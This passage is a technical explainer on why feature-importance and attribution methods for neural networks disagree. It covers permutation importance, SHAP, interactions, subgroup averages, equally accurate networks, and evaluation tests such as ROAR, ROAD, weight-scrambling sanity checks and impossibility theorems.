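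The same paper gives an extreme example, a linear regression with interactions that explains 92% of the variance in Boston house prices. Shuffling a feature that describes land zoning raises the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is about 84, so always guessing the average price would be far more accurate than running the model on the shuffled data. If the features were independent, shuffling one could not raise an accurate model's squared error by much more than twice the variance, or 169, so a larger increase suggests that the features are dependent.

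The researchers then restricted the shuffling. They transformed each feature's values to follow a bell curve, predicted each feature from the others and shuffled only the prediction errors. The zoning feature's score fell from 220 to 0.72, and it was no longer the most important feature.

SHAP had the same problem, although it uses no labels. For a house worth $8,800, property tax had a SHAP value of $448,000. The calculation included impossible combinations of features, and the model predicted a price of about minus $1 million for one of them.

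To check for this, an analyst can plot the network's outputs for real and shuffled rows on the same chart. A long tail that appears only after shuffling shows that the network is extrapolating. This check needs no labels and can reuse the runs that produced the importance scores. For a classifier, logits are better to plot than probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. The network may still be extrapolating when the curves look similar, since it can give an ordinary-looking output for an impossible input.

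Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a formal test for random forests. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers. The test shuffles a feature, measures how far each shuffled row is from the training rows that determine its prediction, and compares this distance with the distance after shuffling the random column. The test clearly flagged features with a correlation of 0.75 but usually not those with a correlation of 0.25.

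The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would not have shown the problem, but every real pair lies on a circle and shuffling moves most pairs off it. The test fails when there are many features, because all the distances become similar. A neural network has no equivalent of the training rows that determine a forest's prediction, so an analyst would need a substitute, such as the distance to the nearest training rows.

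Gradients avoid extrapolation because they use only the network's behaviour at real inputs, but they can miss a feature's effect. Hooker and Mentch note that if the output jumps at a threshold far from any real row, every gradient may be close to zero even though the feature produces a large range of predictions.

### When both kinds of score agree and mislead

The linear model with the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ comes from a simulation by Ewald and colleagues with five features:

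- $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1;
- $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001;
- $x_4$ is $x_3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1;
- the outcome is $x_4 + x_5 + x_4x_5$, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

The outcome is unrelated to $x_1$ or $x_2$. The model learned the term because the two features are almost identical, so the training data contain very little information about the effect of their difference. With 7,000 training rows, the standard error of each coefficient is about 1.2, so a value of 0.36 could easily arise by chance. On real data, the term typically changes a prediction by less than 0.001.

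Shuffling either feature stops the two parts of the term from cancelling, so the term alone gives each feature a permutation importance of about $2 \times 0.36^2 = 0.26$. Prediction-change importance gives the same 0.26 without labels. The term's gradients are +0.36 for $x_1$ and −0.36 for $x_2$, so the two features also have equal importance, well above zero, when measured by gradient size.

As with the exact copy in the earlier example, the scores describe only the model's formula, so their agreement does not show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related to the outcome. Labels do not help, because the term causes almost no error on real data.

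Conditional draws reveal the problem because they keep $x_1$ close to $x_2$, which shrinks the term's contribution to each score to about a millionth of its previous size. Another check is to retrain on a different sample of rows. With a standard error of 1.2, the two coefficients could easily change size or swap signs.

The way a feature is removed also affects the scores of useful features. Conditional permutation importance singled out only $x_5$, and so did LOCO, though $x_4$ also adds a little information beyond the other features, because the outcome depends on the small part of $x_4$ that can't be predicted from $x_3$. For a model that has learned the true formula, conditional draws give $x_4$ a score of only 0.04, compared with 4.02 for $x_5$, while ordinary shuffling gives both a score of about 4. A conflict over $x_4$ would therefore come from its near-copy, $x_3$, and not from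 the labels.

### Interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways of crediting a feature for its interactions. If $u(S)$ is the quantity being explained when only the features in $S$ are available, and $D$ is the full set, then:

- the pure effect, $u(\{i\}) - u(\emptyset)$, is what the feature adds on its own, so it leaves interactions out;
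- the full effect, $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, is what the feature adds to all the others, so it includes every interaction involving the feature;
- the partial effect is the Shapley value, which divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

Their example is a model that computes

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3,$$

where the features are independent and average zero. For the input (2, 2, 3), the five terms are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 12, which add up to a prediction of 23. The pure effect of $x_1$ is 2. Its partial effect is 2 + 4/2 + 12/3 = 8, and its full effect is 2 + 4 + 12 = 18.

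| Feature | Pure effect | Partial effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Feature $x_3$ ranks first by its pure effect but last by its partial and full effects. Only the partial effects add up to the prediction, because the pure effects leave out the interactions and the full effects count them more than once.

Permutation importance and the total Sobol index use full effects; SHAP, SAGE and Shapley effects use partial effects; and partial dependence and the first-order Sobol index use pure effects. Interactions can therefore make a permutation chart and a SHAP chart rank features differently, even when labels make no difference.

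Interactions can also change the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues explained how a language model rated the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" on its own made the rating more negative. Its partial and full effects were positive, however, because it weakens "bad" and strengthens "enjoyable".

To check for interactions, an analyst can calculate a feature's pure and full effects for a sample of predictions, using the same baseline or the same independent draws for both. If the network adds up a separate effect for each feature, the two are equal. A large gap means the feature interacts with others. This takes far less computation than Shapley values because it needs only four sets of features: none, all, the feature alone, and everything except that feature.

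Conditional draws are unsuitable for this check, because correlation can produce a gap without any interaction. The earlier network that computes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ has no interactions, but at a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ alone explains 3.61 of the output's variance, while adding it to the other two explains only 0.19 more.

### Averages that hide subgroups

A feature can have opposite effects in two groups and appear to have no effect on average. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a model that computes

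$$3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where $x_2$ is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the rest. Raising $x_1$ by one unit raises the output by 3 in one group and lowers it by 3 in the other. The pure effect of $x_1$, which averages over $x_2$, is therefore zero. Its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Within each group, the pure and full effects are the same.

Averages can hide differences between subgroups in label-based scores too. Suppose that in the hospital example, the ward shifts stays by a day after major surgery but has no effect after minor surgery, and the network applies the shift to everyone. The ward's average SAGE contribution is +1 for the half of patients who had major surgery and −1 for the other half, so its overall SAGE value is 0. Someone who saw only the overall score might drop a feature that improves predictions for half the patients.

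GRANITE searches for groups within which two explanations agree. It works like a decision tree:

1. Calculate two explanations for each example, such as pure and full effects.
2. Measure how much they differ, adding up the differences over all features and examples.
3. Try splitting the examples on different features, recalculate both explanations within each group and keep the split that reduces the difference most.
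4. Repeat within each group, then undo any splits that made little difference.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals. For a gradient-boosted tree model, it separated working days from other days. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a difference hidden by a single average curve for hour of day.

They also measured how much disagreement remained for a neural network trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage left after one, two and three levels of splitting, averaged over five runs.

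| Explanations compared | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects on predictions | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Pure and full effects on error | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 21% | 9% | 2% |

The bottom row shows that splitting can also reduce disagreements caused by correlation, because features that are correlated overall may be nearly independent within a small enough group.

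These results show that a few groups can account for most of a disagreement, but they do not show that the explanations within those groups are correct. Both explanations describe the same network, so they can agree on a pattern that the network learned by chance. GRANITE compares only explanations of the same quantity, so it cannot reconcile a score for predictions with a score for errors.

Three levels of splitting can create eight groups, and effects that change gradually may require many more. The computation also grows quickly with the number of examples, because GRANITE combines each feature's value from one example with the remaining values from every other. With 1,000 examples and ten features, it runs the network about ten million times. A faster first check is to split the data on one or two features that seem likely to matter, such as sex or working day, and compare the rankings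 within each group.

### Equally accurate networks

The remaining cause is which network the analyst is explaining. Suppose the outcome is $2x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Three networks compute $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. All three make identical, perfect predictions, so the analyst cannot use labels to tell which network is better. But shuffling gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 8 and 0 in the first network, 0 and 8 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third.

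*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this kind of reversal is always possible in ordinary training when features are correlated. If a network ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, swapping the weights on those two inputs gives a network that ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$. Training from random weights does not favour either input, so it can produce both networks. The theorem does not establish how often the order reverses, and reversals might be very rare if one feature is much more useful than the other.

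*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared the SHAP values of four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, trained on 24 datasets. It compared the models in pairs, using only cases for which all five predicted the same class. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models had at least one different feature in their top three. In 35.4%, the rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5.

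The 76.8% figure can overstate the disagreement because it counts two models as different even if they share two of their top three features and nearly tie on the third. The models had no top-three features in common in only 8.0% of comparisons. They also only had to predict the same class, so one could give it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Some of the differences in SHAP values therefore reflect real differences in the predicted probabilities.

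These comparisons did not include neural networks, but a smaller experiment in the same study did. Pairs of neural networks had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, compared with 10.0% for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% for pairs of linear models. For pairs of different kinds of model, the figure was between 40.1% and 48.8%. Changing the kind of model made disagreement more common, but retraining a neural network was often enough to cause it.

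Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked at which random parts of training cause these differences. They trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying only one thing in each group: the starting weights, the order of the training examples or the units that dropout switches off. They compared four label-free explanations when two accurate networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap between the top features. On images, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects.

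Two methods applied to the same network explain the same function, so an analyst can trace a disagreement between them to choices such as how they remove features or credit interactions. But if one method gives different explanations for two networks, both can be correct because they explain different functions.

In one of Thackshanaramana B's examples, a logistic regression and a tree-based model predict people's incomes. Sex is consistently among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for the tree-based model. An auditor should not try to reconcile the two results, because one model may rely on sex more than the other. Only the result for the model the company uses matters to the audit. A researcher who wants to know what affects income has a harder problem, because either ranking could be peculiar to its model.

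To see how much a ranking depends on the particular network, an analyst can train several networks from different starting weights, keep those with similar held-out error and apply the same method to each. If the rankings differ, the analyst can repeat the comparison with conditional draws to help find the reason. Scores computed this way depend only on a network's outputs for realistic inputs, so networks that give the same outputs for all such inputs must get the same scores. For the three networks that compute $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, the Shapley effects are 2 for each feature in every network. If the rankings still differ with accurate conditional draws, the networks must make different predictions for realistic inputs.

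## Testing which ranking is right

Knowing why two rankings differ doesn't settle which one to use. Researchers have tried to decide by deleting the top-ranked inputs, scrambling the network, or planting a known answer in the data. Each test measures something different, so a ranking can pass one and fail another.

### Removing the top-ranked features

In a removal test, an analyst deletes features in order of rank, most important first. If the ranking is good, the early deletions should have a large effect. The analyst can measure that effect with labels, as a rise in error, or without them, as a change in the network's output.

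That choice can determine which ranking does better in the test. In the hospital network with six features, permutation importance ranked emergency admission, which the network underuses, above being over 65, which it overuses. The label-free version reversed the two. The table shows the results of replacing each feature with its average.

| Feature removed | Rise in mean squared error | Mean squared change in output |
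|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Over 65 | 0 | 4 |

The label-based ranking does better if the test measures changes in the error, and the label-free ranking does better if it measures changes in the output. Removing the age feature does not reduce accuracy, because the network overuses it so badly that its predictions are no better with it than without it. An auditor checking for a forbidden input should therefore look at the output, and a hospital deciding which measurements to keep should look at the error.

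The result also depends on how the test removes features. In Covert and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, each ranking did best when the test hid pixels the same way as the method that produced the ranking. Rankings that give suppressors importance also score better on removal tests, because deleting a suppressor hurts the network. Haufe and colleagues list pixel flipping, a removal test for images, among the techniques that give suppressors importance.

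### Retraining after removal

A photograph with half its pixels greyed out looks like nothing in the training data, so the network may fail because it is extrapolating, whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this:

1. Train a network and score every pixel in every training and test image.
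2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, starting with 10% of them and going up to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network was 76.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers removed a random 90% of pixels, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%.

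Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three photograph datasets, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random.

These results reflect the information in the images more than the original network because, as with LOCO, a retrained network can make up for what is missing. If the original network uses one feature and ignores an exact copy, ROAR gives a ranking no credit for correctly putting the used feature first. *GANMEX* (2020) makes a similar point, that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant inputs can hide a loss of information,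 but they argue that when accuracy does fall, the original network very probably relied on what they removed.

Their artificial data show that the two questions can have very different answers. Four of 16 features contained the signal, and a shared random disturbance affected all 16. To test the worst possible ranking, they deleted the 12 features without signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until the deletions reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

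But the 12 features are suppressors. A linear model fitted to all 16 features will generally use them to cancel the disturbance, so deleting them damages that model. A model retrained without them can instead cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another. The result without retraining therefore arguably describes the original model better.

ROAR can also penalise a good ranking. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the class is the side of the image an object is on. A good map marks the object and ROAR greys it out, but the position of the grey patch still reveals the class, so a retrained network can still be accurate. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only the shapes of the removed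 regions was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images.

Rong and colleagues instead filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the shape of the deleted area hard to detect. They then compared two versions of the test, one deleting the most important pixels first and the other the least important. Both should favour the same methods. With a fixed fill colour, the two versions' rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01, so they did not agree. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The new fill also made integrated gradients with SmoothGrad the best of four related methods in both versions, where before it had been the worst in one and the best in the other. Retraining made little difference to the results, so their test, ROAD, skips it and takes about 1% as long as the test with retraining.

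A map can score better on both tests without containing any more information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in a bird dataset without using any information about a network. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Both tests therefore favour maps with large solid regions. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of what they remove.

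### Scrambling the network

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a neural network, yet its output can pass for a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests to catch explanation methods whose maps also don't depend on what the network learned. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The other trains the same kind of network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

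Gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights image regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation barely responded to the random weights. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still looked like the original image, and the sizes of their scores stayed correlated with the original sizes, but the signed scores lost almost all correlation as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so the shape of the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradients are.

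Training on shuffled labels produces a different network, so a sound label-free map should change as well. Shuffling the labels therefore does not separate label-based methods from label-free ones. The tests also rarely help in choosing between permutation importance and SHAP, because both are calculated from the network's outputs and normally change when the weights do.

Later work showed that a good method can fail the tests. A digit on a black background is the only object in the image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks with more than one object. One task paired two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because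 it highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

Doing well when the weights are scrambled doesn't always make a method better either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on that check but clearly beat them in a removal test. The removal test measures how the output changes when parts of the image are blurred, so it needs no labels.

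Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. First, the scrambling test gives better scores to maps that change more, so pure noise, which changes completely each time, scores very well. Second, scrambling the later layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output before or after scrambling, so an accurate map should give it a low score both times. In a network with shortcut connections that bypass some layers, even the outputs stayed noticeably correlated with the originals after the researchers scrambled a layer. The test can therefore detect a method whose maps don't depend on the network, but it is a poor way to rank the other methods.

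### Planting a known answer

Researchers who generate their own data know which features determine the label. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) built four datasets in which two to six features jointly determined the label, then added random features for a total of up to 2,048. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples. One task was a version of exclusive-or, and in another the positive examples formed a ring.

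Saliency methods applied to neural networks became unreliable as the number of random features grew. Importance scores from random forests, which come from the labels used in training, were more reliable on average. The neural networks may have had more trouble finding the pattern among so many random features. This is a likelier explanation than the use of labels, because TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, was among the best methods and uses no labels. A test with a planted answer therefore evaluates the network as well as the explanation.

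*Feature salience* checked what its networks had learned. The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, added a translucent watermark to some of them, and trained 25 networks in each of three conditions. The table shows each group's AUC on test images like those it was trained on, and on images where the watermark was equally common for cats and dogs.

| Training condition | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | AUC on similar images | AUC on balanced images |
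|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark predicts the class | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Watermark is balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the top row learned to rely on the watermark as a shortcut. If attribution maps reveal what a network has learned, the maps for these networks should give the watermark much more importance than the maps for the others do.

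The importance of the marked area hardly depended on the watermark's role in training. The researchers applied five label-free methods: integrated gradients, an approximation of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. In all three conditions, the marked area received roughly twice the average importance when a test image had the watermark, and about average importance when it didn't. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or had been balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

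So when a label-free map highlights a watermark, that is very weak evidence that the watermark helps to predict the class. The maps responded mainly to how much the watermark stood out, and an edge detector that ignored the network highlighted it too. The researchers also reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The images and the accuracy of the networks stayed essentially the same, but for the SHAP approximation and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. This is probably partly because a baseline of zero favours large values.

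The study doesn't prove that label-free methods can never detect a shortcut. It tested one kind of network with default settings, and it used the absolute sizes of the scores, which hide whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog". But people often look at maps of absolute sizes. The networks with the shortcut did differ from the others in their accuracy on labelled images where the watermark no longer predicted the class.

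### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

Whole families of methods cannot answer certain questions about a network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied questions about what happens when a feature changes a little from its current value. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, and a radiologist might ask whether changing a mark on an X-ray would affect the diagnosis.

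Their theorem covers every local method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline prediction. Linear here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

For example, three networks predict the benefit of a drug from a single feature, its dose. All three predict 0 for no drug and 5 for 10 mg.

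| Network | Predicted benefit as the dose rises | Score for 10 mg (baseline 0 mg) | Gradient at 10 mg | Effect of a slightly higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises by 0.5 per mg throughout | 5 | 0.5 | benefit rises |
| B | rises by 1 per mg up to 7.5 mg, then falls by 1 per mg | 5 | −1 | benefit falls |
| C | rises by 1 per mg up to 5 mg, then stays level | 5 | 0 | no change |

Completeness requires the score to be 5 in every case, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to raise the dose. The argument is similar with more features. Bilodeau and colleagues construct a network with any chosen score and any chosen behaviour near the current input by changing the function further away.

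They state the result in terms of a user who must decide between two possible behaviours from the score alone, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the network has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance when it has the second, each for the least favourable network. For any rule the user might follow,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

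No rule based on the score can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the last condition.

So a positive SHAP value doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero doesn't imply that the output would stay the same. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which do predict how the output responds to small enough changes, as the table shows. The theorem doesn't involve labels, so it isn't a reason to switch to a label-based score. It is also separate from the result in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which concerns rankings that reverse between equally good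 networks.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues say that most methods work for linear models, but they also prove that problems are common in a very simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases.

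They also tested trained networks on five data tables and three image collections. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The theorem therefore matters in practice, although the image test changed single pixels, which few people would want to change one at a time.

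Another reply is that the scores were never meant to answer this question. A score of 5 for the dose correctly compares 10 mg with none, and the gradient of 0 for network C would badly mislead someone asking whether the drug contributes anything. Koenen and Wright found that integrated gradients and SHAP approximations tracked known effects well, but they measured effects relative to a reference point, in data without interactions, so their result is compatible with the theorem. The theorem is a reason to doubt a common way of reading SHAP values, though the arithmetic behind them is correct.

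*Explainability is Not a Game* gives an example without continuous features. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student does. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students and 0 for everyone else. If every combination of features is equally likely, the SHAP values for an honours student from an urban home who studies science are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for studying science.

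Yet honours status is the only feature that matters for this student's prediction. Removing it changes the prediction from 1 to 0, while changing either or both of the others has no effect. The SHAP values correctly add up to the difference between 1 and the average prediction of 1.42. As with the hospital rooms earlier, honours status scores zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

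### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the network on changed inputs. For the drug, this means rerunning the network at 11 mg, and for the student, changing each feature and looking at the new prediction.

When a feature can take many values, the analyst has to sample some of them. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and the analyst wants to know whether it varies by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. The simplest test tries $n$ random values in that range and raises an alarm if any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. It never raises a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that its sensitivity is

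$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the network are enough to detect a sensitive feature 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels under a watermark, meeting the same standard takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is feasible for a small network but slow for a large one. An auditor checking whether a lender's network uses an applicant's recorded sex needs only one extra run per applicant, with that entry changed, to see whether it affects the output.
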